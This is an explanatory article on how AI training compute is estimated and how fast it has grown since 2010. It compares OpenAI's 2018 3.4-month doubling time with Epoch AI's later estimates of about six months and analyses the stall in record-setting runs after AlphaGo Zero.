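# How fast AI training compute has grown since 2010, and why the largest runs slowed after 2018

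## What training compute is and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in the final training run of an AI model. During training, a program feeds the model examples, such as images or pieces of text, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each example requires a roughly fixed number of multiplications and additions for a given model, and larger models require more, so the total rises with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have generally performed better, and because algorithms and data, the other main inputs to AI progress, are much harder to quantify.

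Most discussion of how fast training compute has grown goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on May 16, 2018. They analyzed about 15 systems released since 2012, including the image classifier AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces a wording that gives 3.5 months.) A doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. Later studies of far more models put the doubling time near six months, and growth among the very largest runs appears to have slowed around 2018.

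### The unit, and what goes into the total

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the research organization's public database of AI models, counts this step as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they state chip speeds. Some authors count it as one, which halves the figure for the same run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed. Older papers often give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁰.

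Training compute includes only the computation that produced the finished model. If developers first trained a general model and then built on it, the total includes both stages. It excludes failed runs and experiments, mostly because papers seldom report them. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) mentions one project in which the exploratory work took about as much computation as the final training. Leaving out such work understates the total computation a developer used, but it distorts the growth rate only if the ratio of experiments to final runs has changed over the years.

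### Counting operations

One way to estimate the total is to work it out from the model's design and the amount of data. For language models the arithmetic is short. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model first computes a prediction (the forward pass), and this takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out:

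training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is the standard worked example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the calculation. The model has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute comes to 6 × 174.6 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This calculation leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and typically accounted for less than 10 percent of the total in models of that kind.

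The rule was still standard in 2026, with adjustments. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the count has to use those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 30 times too high. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass to generate the answers and another for a reference model to evaluate them, on top of the usual training compute. By the same arithmetic, this raises the total from 6 to about 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token. Image models often reuse the same parameters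 across different parts of a picture, so estimating their compute requires counting connections or adding up the operations layer by layer.

### Chip time

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or each other. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model of that name, contains all four numbers. The largest version was trained on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, each with a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, for 57.7 days at 56.5 percent utilization. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the compute used to train GPT-3.

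Few papers are this complete, and utilization is usually the missing figure. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33 percent for graphics chips when they had no better estimate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) says that its researchers often assumed 10 percent, and the organization's current rules give 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that the chips used to train GPT-3 ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of their peak of 125 trillion. Assuming one third for every model would therefore overstate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of about 1.7 and understate LaMDA's by about the same factor.

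Those GPT-3 figures can't be used to check the count above. Patterson and colleagues calculated the 14.8 days by dividing OpenAI's published total by the speed of the chips, so running 10,000 chips at that speed for 14.8 days necessarily gives the same total, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

A better test is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six therefore gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a model card that covers the whole family, lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model, and Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the BF16 number format. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, that comes to between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two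 estimates match at about 35 percent utilization.

### How large the errors are

For well-documented models, estimates of training compute are typically uncertain by about a factor of two. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which contains the worked calculations behind the 2018 estimate, aims to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. It calculates AlexNet's training compute both ways, getting 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from chip time. The two methods differ by a more typical amount for LaMDA, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists with 137 billion parameters, 674 billion training tokens and 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.6 times the chip-time figure. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares the methods on a handful of models and finds that the results never differ by more than a factor of 1.7. It recommends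 counting wherever the design and the data are known, since counting doesn't require a guess about utilization.

The uncertainty is much larger for models whose developers disclose little. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence. With 90 percent probability, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest, which is the grade GPT-4 has. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) counted 897 models in the database, of which 451 had a value for training compute and only 122 had the training time, number of chips and chip model all on record.

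### From single estimates to a growth rate

A growth rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, training compute rose about 120-fold in 50 months, doubling every 7.2 months. From GPT-3 to LaMDA in January 2022, it rose by a factor of 1.8 at most, a doubling time of two years or longer. Researchers therefore fit a line to many models at once.

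They plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date. Something that multiplies by a constant factor every year becomes a straight line on such a plot, and ordinary linear regression finds the line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The annual growth factor is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A slope of 0.62, for instance, means compute grows by a factor of 4.17 a year and doubles every 5.8 months. A doubling time of T months corresponds to an annual growth factor of 2 to the power 12/T.

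| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | about 3,100 times |
| 5.7 months | 4.3 times | about 1,500 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| 10 months | 2.3 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | about 6 times |

The last column shows why a difference of a few months in doubling time matters. Extrapolating the 2018 trend for five years predicts runs about 200 times larger than assuming a six-month doubling time does. By contrast, raising the growth rate from four to five times a year shortens the doubling time by less than a month.

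Researchers usually estimate a fitted slope's margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw models at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some models therefore appear more than once and others not at all, so a line fitted to the sample has a slightly different slope. After hundreds of repetitions, the spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on which models happen to be in the data. In one analysis, Epoch AI did this 500 times and found a median growth of 4.17 times a year, with 80 percent of the results between 3.74 and 4.62, or doubling times of 5.4 to 6.3 months.

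Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, calculated confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples of their data. They also multiplied every compute figure by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. With few models, the interval can be too wide to be useful. Their fit to 13 game-playing systems gave a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the 95 percent interval ran from no growth to more than a tenfold rise every year.

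Over a long period, errors of a factor of two in single estimates barely change the slope. The 300,000-fold rise in OpenAI's analysis amounts to about 18 doublings. If the last system had used only half the compute that OpenAI estimated, there would have been about 17, and the doubling time between the first and last systems would have been 3.6 months instead of 3.4. An error that affects all models equally, such as a utilization rate that is always too low, shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Errors that change over time can bias the slope. If the estimates were correct at the start of a six-year period and half the true value at the end, a real doubling time of 6 months would appear to be 6.5 months. Neither the bootstrap nor a random adjustment of the estimates can detect this kind of drift. The effect is still small compared with the gap between 3.4 and 6 months, so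 errors in the compute estimates alone are unlikely to explain that gap.

### Three samples of models

The choice of models can make a larger difference. Sevilla and colleagues studied what they called milestone models, which Epoch AI now calls notable models. To qualify, a system needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the best previous results, or deployment in a notable setting. Models from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so they used their own judgment for those.

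Since 2024, Epoch AI has defined frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It excludes fine-tuned versions of existing models, which left 63 frontier models from 2018 onward in one dataset. The narrowest group is record-setting models, which used more compute than any earlier model.

These samples need not grow at the same rate. Influential work often uses little compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train in 2017 by OpenAI's estimate, less than the 0.117 that the image classifier ResNet had needed in 2015. A sample of notable models includes such work, so its slope depends partly on how the mix of small and large projects shifts over time. Among record-setting models, one unusually large project can hold the record for years, and the sample gains no new points in that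 time, even if many models come close. Sevilla and colleagues advise caution with trends in record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate them. The top-ten rule is less exposed to this problem because a model can enter without beating the record.

Amodei and Hernandez chose systems for their 2018 analysis that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. The resulting set does not match any of the three definitions. They left the Transformer paper out of the trend and listed it separately as an example of important work that used modest compute. Their 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes a hand-picked group near the top of the compute range, over a period that ended with some exceptionally large runs.

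## Record runs: the stall between 2017 and 2021

The largest system in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in October 2017. OpenAI made no firm forecast but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* plotted estimates for later large models on OpenAI's chart. Lyzhov looked for the most compute-intensive experiments he could find and concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI described it.

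His main result is that the compute of the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, or once every 3.6 months, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Sevilla and colleagues, who count seven added models, summarize the finding by noting that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. They list the result as a doubling time of more than two years.

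### The estimates behind the comparison

Lyzhov estimated compute for most of the later models from chip time, assuming 33 percent utilization. Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, which he converted to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero. The image generator BigGAN came to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold to only 10²⁰. He had no compute data for iGPT-XL, OpenAI's largest image model, so he multiplied the figure for a smaller version by five, the compute ratio between two GPT-3 versions that matched the iGPT models in size, and got 3.3 × 10²².

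He makes an arithmetic error in his estimate for a version of GShard, a Google translation model. He lists 235.5 core-years of training and a result of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, but his inputs multiply out to 2.6 × 10²³. The corrected figure is near AlphaGo Zero's and still below GPT-3's, so his conclusion holds.

A disagreement over AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, mattered more. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP was based on 600 agents each training for 14 days on 16 TPUs. If it was right, AlphaStar used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and the 2018 trend was roughly on track, with no stall. Lyzhov argued that the estimate was based on a misreading of DeepMind's blog post, which he took to mean that the whole project lasted 14 days and the agents trained one after another. Using inputs from DeepMind's later paper in *Nature* (12 agents, 44 days, 32 TPUs each), he got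 2 × 10²³. A commenter then pointed out that he had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest.

### How far the largest runs fell below the trend

Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend line in 2021 would have taken a run roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Simple compounding from AlphaGo Zero gives a much larger figure, about 3,500 times GPT-3. At 3.4 months per doubling, the 42 months from October 2017 to April 2021 allow 12.4 doublings, which would make a run about 5,200 times larger than AlphaGo Zero.

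The gap arises because AlphaGo Zero lies above the trend line, which OpenAI fitted to all 15 systems on its chart. Small systems pull the line down, such as DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games with about 200 times less compute than AlexNet. A rough refit puts the line at a little over 100 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, about 15 times below AlphaGo Zero. From that point, the same 12.4 doublings give a run about 230 times larger than GPT-3. The remaining difference from Lyzhov's round figure of 100 is equivalent to four months of growth at the 2018 rate.

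Both numbers are correct, but they measure different shortfalls. AlexNet lies about as far above the fitted line as AlphaGo Zero does, so the biggest systems on the chart grew at nearly the same rate as the line but at a higher level. GPT-3 belongs with those systems, and compared with them it fell short by a factor of thousands. Part of the shortfall also comes from GPT-3's age when Lyzhov wrote in April 2021. The model was about 25 times below the fitted line when OpenAI published it in May 2020, and the line rose about ninefold over the next 11 months.

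### Did GPT-3 set a record?

Later estimates suggest a slightly deeper stall. A 2025 version of Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* gives 3.41 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3. By these figures, GPT-3 used 8 percent less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so it never held the record.

The GPT-3 figure is solid because it comes from OpenAI's own paper. The AlphaGo Zero figure is much rougher. The program learned by playing against itself, and the table's notes include a cross-check that multiplies 29 million games by 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move to get 4.9 billion seconds of play. Converting that time into FLOP requires assumptions about the chips.

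OpenAI allowed for an error of a factor of two or three in its estimates, and an error that size greatly changes a growth rate calculated from only two models. With Lyzhov's ratio of 1.5, compute doubled every 53 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. If AlphaGo Zero used a third of the compute that this ratio implies, the doubling time was 14 months. Epoch AI's figures show no growth. The 3.4-month trend would have required a more than 500-fold increase over the same 31 months, so no reasonable revision of the estimates would put GPT-3 on that trend. The slowdown in the record is therefore well established, but the growth rate during it is close to unknown.

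### Fits to the record-setting models

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to record-setting models. For the years after 2015, they did so both with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a closely related DeepMind program from earlier in 2017.

| Record-setting models | Number | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.1 to 11.9 | 0.81 |
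| 2016–2022, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.3 to 19.3 | 0.66 |
| 2016–2022, without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 6.1 to about 12 | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. For the middle row, the paper's text gives a doubling time of one year, but its table gives 8.5 months, and this discrepancy appears in more than one version of the PDF. The table is probably right, because a rough refit to the seven models also gives about 8.5 months. In the last row, the paper's upper limit of 7.1 months is a misprint, since it is below the central estimate. The upper limit shown here, 12 months, is calculated from the lower limit for the slope, 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

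Adding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero shortens the list of record runs from nine to seven, because AlphaZero, Megatron-BERT, AlphaStar and GPT-3 count as records only if those two models are left out. With the pair included, the first five records fall between October 2015 and October 2017. On Epoch AI's current figures, compute rose about 900-fold in those two years, doubling every 2.5 months. The next record came almost four years later, with the language model Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG passed it two months after that. A line through all seven points gives a doubling time of 8.5 months, which is much slower than growth during the steep climb and faster than growth during the long plateau.

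Excluding the two programs gives a much tidier trend, with compute growing at nearly the same rate as before 2016. The case for excluding them is that, according to Epoch AI, they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and nothing of similar size followed until Meena in 2020. But they were real training runs, so any account of the most compute a developer had used by 2018 has to include them.

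### What a series of records can measure

A record run is the largest known training run up to its date. After October 2017 it was clear that a company could put more than 10²³ FLOP into one model, but no known project went much further for almost four years. This plateau helps show what the best-funded developers can do, but it is little evidence of the typical rate of growth, because one or two projects determine the slope of the record trend.

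Training compute still grew substantially below the record in those years. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. GPT-3 only matched AlphaGo Zero's training compute, but it used 37 times as much as RoBERTa Large, a Facebook language model from 11 months earlier.

One missing or revised model can also add or remove a jump in a list of records, though it would barely change the trend in a broad sample. AlphaGo Fan, the first version of DeepMind's Go program, appears on the 2022 list as a sudden jump in October 2015. By current estimates, it used 16 times as much compute as the list's previous record holder, a Microsoft image classifier. But Epoch AI's newer data include SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 that used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and AlphaGo Fan exceeded that by less than a third. The estimate for AlphaZero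 in the same data is 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little for a record even if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded.

The choice of endpoints matters just as much. The following doubling times all come from Epoch AI's estimates for pairs of large models:

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 730,000 times | 3.1 months |
| SB-LM, June 2007 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 240,000 times | 6.9 months |
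| AlphaGo Lee, January 2016 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 165 times | 7.1 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 0.9 times | no growth |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 2.5 times | 36 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | PaLM, April 2022 | 7.3 times | 19 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 62 times | 11 months |

Most of the contrast comes from AlphaGo Zero, which makes growth look very fast when a series ends with it and slow when a series starts with it. The doubling time of "more than two years" depended on ending the series during the plateau. Extending the series to Google's PaLM, a language model that appeared only six months after Megatron-Turing NLG, cuts the doubling time from 36 months to 19, and extending it to OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts it to 11.

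OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time has a similar weakness, because it depends on which model starts the trend. SB-LM, a statistical language model from 2007 with no neural network, used about three times as much compute as AlexNet did five years later. Starting from SB-LM instead of AlexNet makes the doubling time more than twice as long. If SB-LM is excluded because it counts phrases rather than training a neural network, then the fast rate reflects neural networks catching up with the hardware already in use elsewhere, which can't last.

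The 2018 figure holds up better in one respect, because it is a fit to 15 systems rather than a ratio of two. In a rough refit, dropping the outliers AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero lengthens the doubling time only to just under four months. Most of the difference between 3.4 months and six must therefore come from the years the data cover and the other models in the sample.

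## Broad samples of notable models: from 3.4 months to about six

In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a dataset of 123 machine learning systems released between 1952 and 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had analyzed. A line fitted to the 98 systems from 2010 onward gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 4.4 a year, compared with 11.5 under the 2018 trend.

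### The 2022 dataset

The researchers gathered candidate systems from literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most cited papers at major conferences and Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. Every system had to learn from data, have experimental results, advance the state of the art and qualify as notable. When several papers described the same system, the researchers kept only the most influential paper.

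Before fitting any trend, the researchers removed systems that used exceptionally little compute for their time. They compared the logarithm of each system's compute with the average for systems published within a year and a half of it, and dropped those more than two standard deviations below. According to the paper's text, this removed five systems, although one of its charts marks seven. Most came from areas that were new to machine learning, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. They kept systems with unusually high compute because they wanted to study the models that push compute upward. Removing only low outliers can bias the slope, but with so few systems involved, the effect on the doubling time is probably a fraction of a month.

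The random factor of up to two applied to every estimate in the bootstrap is tiny compared with the differences between models. In Epoch AI's later version of the data, the notable models of 2019 range from 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a small language model to 1.1 × 10²³ for AlphaStar, a ratio of almost two million. The trend line runs through the middle of this wide range, so it's a poor guide to how much compute any single project will use.

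The start date matters much less here than for record runs. Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 leaves 91 systems and a doubling time of 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training large neural networks on graphics chips by then, and speech recognition groups turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet. Growth was far slower before 2010, with compute doubling about every 21 months for the 19 systems from 1952 to 2009, close to the pace of Moore's law.

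### Refitting OpenAI's period

An appendix to the paper tests whether the larger sample explains the slower rate. It fits new trend lines to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, and to the years after it.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Fitted line, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP |
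| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² FLOP |

Over the period OpenAI studied, a sample with twice as many systems, selected by a written rule, gives nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI's. Changing the sample accounts for only 0.3 months of the increase, and adding the next four years of models accounts for the other two months. The period covered therefore matters far more than the number of models or how OpenAI chose them.

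The last row gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for both periods together, longer than the 3.7 months for the first period or the 4.5 months for the second. This is because the second period's line starts well below the end of the first. As the final column shows, the first line ends at 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts in the same month at 5 × 10¹⁹, about 20 times lower. A single line across both periods has to average over that drop, so it rises more slowly than either.

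The line fitted to the first period reaches about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at its midpoint, around May 2015, and the line fitted to the second reaches about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at its midpoint, around January 2020. That is a 700-fold rise in a little under five years, or one doubling every six months. The slope of the combined line depends mostly on this gap between the two groups of models, and less on the slope within each group.

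The apparent 20-fold drop in compute in December 2017 is an artifact of splitting the data at AlphaZero. DeepMind's Go programs all appeared in the two years before that date and raise the end of the first trend line, while the typical notable model of early 2018 used much less compute. Splitting the data at the start of 2016 instead removes the paradox. The doubling time is then 5.3 months for the 20 earlier systems and 6.7 months for the 79 later ones, and the combined figure of 5.6 months falls between them. The second line now starts about three times as high as the first ends.

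The interval for OpenAI's period runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even the fast growth of those years is compatible with a constant doubling time of 5.7 months and some luck in when particular models appeared. The interval for the whole span, 4.9 to 6.8 months, excludes OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. That figure was therefore a fair description of its own period but a poor estimate for the whole span.

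### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues offer two ways to read these results. Under the first, all models follow a single trend, with training compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterward. Under the second, a separate group of very large models, including the AlphaGo programs and GPT-3, split off in late 2015. Compute for that group started much higher but grew more slowly, doubling roughly every ten months. Compute for the other models kept growing at about the same rate as before, doubling every 4.5 months up to AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it. OpenAI's rate would then come from mixing the two groups just as the very large models appeared.

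They favor the second reading for two reasons. Lyzhov had already found that the single trend broke down after 2017, whereas two trends fit the later models. They also think the large models resulted from a sudden change in funding, as companies became willing to spend far more on one project than earlier trends suggested. They cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These costs fall over time, which fits a one-time jump in spending better than a steady rise.

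The paper's numbers support this reading less than its conclusion suggests. The appendix states that either the longer period or the separation of large models is enough to explain the gap with OpenAI. But removing the seven large models from OpenAI's period only lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than halfway to 5.7. From 2012 to 2022, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large models.

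Separating out the large models also doesn't fully remove the drop at the end of 2017. Among the remaining models, the first line ends at 10²⁰ FLOP and the second starts at 2 × 10¹⁹, five times lower. The growth rate across both periods is again slower than the rate in either one. The large models explain most of the drop, and the rest probably reflects which smaller systems happened to enter the dataset in those years.

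The researchers first decided by eye which models belonged to the large group, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They disclose this and say they are not confident in the distinction. The longer period explains the gap either way, so the overall doubling time of about six months doesn't depend on whether the large models are a separate group.

### The ten-billion-fold rise

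In a summary of the paper on Epoch AI's website, Sevilla and colleagues write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, with a doubling time of around five to six months. These two figures are inconsistent. Over twelve years, doubling every six months multiplies compute by about 17 million, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 470 million. A 10-billion-fold rise in the same time requires a doubling every 4.3 months.

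The two statements measure different things. The doubling time describes the fitted line, which rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010 to 6 × 10²² in early 2022, a factor of 60 million. This is more than 17 million because the fitted doubling time is 5.6 months rather than six, and the difference compounds over 12 years. The 10 billion figure appears to come from comparing the smallest models at the start with the largest at the end.

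Epoch AI's later estimates allow a rough check. A small image classifier from the University of Montreal used 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in May 2010, about a third of the fitted value for that year. Megatron-Turing NLG used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2021, about 14 times the fitted value at the end of the line. That is 2.5 billion times as much compute as the classifier used, whereas reading the ends of the chart as 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ gives a ratio of 10 billion.

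Such a comparison combines growth over time with differences in compute between models at any one time. The same method applied to 2019 alone would give an increase of almost two million-fold within a year. Only the fitted rate is usable for projections.

### The 2024 update

Between 2022 and 2024, Epoch AI more than tripled the number of compute estimates in the dataset for the years since 2010. Using 333 notable models released up to May 2024, it found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90 percent interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. The 2022 estimate, a factor of 4.4 a year, lies inside that interval, so the earlier result held up.

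The models released after February 2022 are a harder test of the first estimate because they could not have influenced it. Their training compute grew by an estimated factor of 4.4 a year, the same as the earlier rate, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, which means a doubling time anywhere from 20 months to 3.4 months. The new models alone therefore can't rule out even OpenAI's 2018 trend.

The interval is so wide because models scatter more around the trend line than the line rises in 27 months. At 4.4 times a year, compute grows about 28-fold in that period, while the average squared error in Epoch AI's fits implies that a typical notable model lies a factor of about 60 above or below the line. A few unusually small or large models near either end can therefore change the slope a lot. The agreement between the two estimates of 4.4 times a year is reassuring but partly luck.

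Epoch AI also tested whether growth had changed pace. It compared a simple exponential with three alternatives:

- a kinked trend, whose growth rate changes at one date
- a discontinuous trend, which may also jump in level at that date
- hyperbolic growth, which speeds up continuously

The comparison uses the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The simple exponential has the best score, 1,352, against 1,355 for hyperbolic growth, 1,358 for the kinked trend and 1,361 for the discontinuous one.

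The result isn't firm. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on resampled data, the kinked trend beat the simple one in 42 percent of the samples and the discontinuous trend in 46 percent. In a second test, where each curve was fitted to nine tenths of the models and used to predict the rest, all four curves had nearly the same error. The best kinked fit puts the change in December 2018, with compute growing by a factor of 5.6 a year afterward, but the interval for the date runs from 2013 to 2023. The upper limit for the later growth rate is above a factor of 100,000 a year, which is only possible when the break falls so late that very few models determine the final slope.

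Epoch AI concludes that it can't rule out an acceleration. Slower growth in the earlier years makes one somewhat more plausible. Training compute for notable models released before June 2020 grew only 3.2 times a year (interval 2.7 to 3.8), compared with 4.1 times a year over the full period. Whatever happened to the largest runs around 2018, the broad sample shows no sign of a slowdown then, and if anything its growth picked up.

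A later fit by Epoch AI uses 428 notable models, the most recent from September 2025. Its results table gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2, while the headline above the chart gives 4.4. At either rate, compute doubles every five to six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, now leads with frontier language models rather than notable models. The training compute of frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020.

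A single estimate has little effect on a broad sample. The same list of 428 models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the figure in Epoch AI's table of compute-intensive models. Epoch AI gives no reason for the difference, but it noted in its 2024 analysis that most of the program's compute went into simulated games, so the lower figure may leave those out. A change of that size moves the annual growth factor by less than 1 percent in a fit to 428 models. In the refit of OpenAI's period, which has 31 models, it would lengthen the doubling time from 3.7 months to roughly four.

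### Biases in the sample

The samples above include only models that someone judged notable and whose compute could be estimated. Adding more such models reduces random error but not any bias from this selection. As with errors in the compute estimates, that bias affects the estimated growth rate only if it changes over the years.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed three biases in the dataset. It leans toward academic publications, so it contains less about closed commercial systems. It also leans toward work in English, which they consider a minor problem because most published research is in English, and toward models that seem notable, which tend to be large and recent.

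They expected this last tendency to make the doubling time look longer than it is, apparently because the largest models had been growing more slowly than the rest. They thought a larger dataset would shorten the doubling time in recent years because it would include more small experiments. A simpler effect works in the opposite direction. If the sample favors large models more strongly among recent releases than among older ones, the right-hand end of the line rises and growth looks too fast.

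The later data suggest that the simpler effect is the stronger one. As the dataset grew, it came to include many small models from the late 2010s. The list of 428 models has 82 from 2017 to 2019, and 20 of those are language models that used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 20 are variants of an older design that set records on small text benchmarks. With models like these included, estimated growth up to June 2020 was only 3.2 times a year, compared with 4.4 times in the 2022 dataset, although the 2022 figure covers a period that ran almost two years longer.

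Small models then disappear from the list. Of the 38 notable models from 2019, 23 used less than 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but no notable model from 2024 or 2025 did. Part of this change is real, since it now takes far more compute to lead on most benchmarks, but the list's rules for inclusion may also account for some of it.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the criteria as of June 2026, adds one that the 2022 paper didn't have. A model now counts as notable if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This selects directly on the quantity the trend is supposed to measure. The threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model, so growth at the frontier affects the broad sample.

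Timing adds to the effect because an expensive model qualifies on release, while a cheap one must first top a benchmark, attract a million monthly users or accumulate citations. The new rules lengthen the wait for citations by raising the threshold from 1,000 to 5,000. (Epoch AI's general description of the database still gives 1,000.) Epoch AI's staff can add other models at their discretion, which may offset part of the effect but also makes the sample harder to reproduce.

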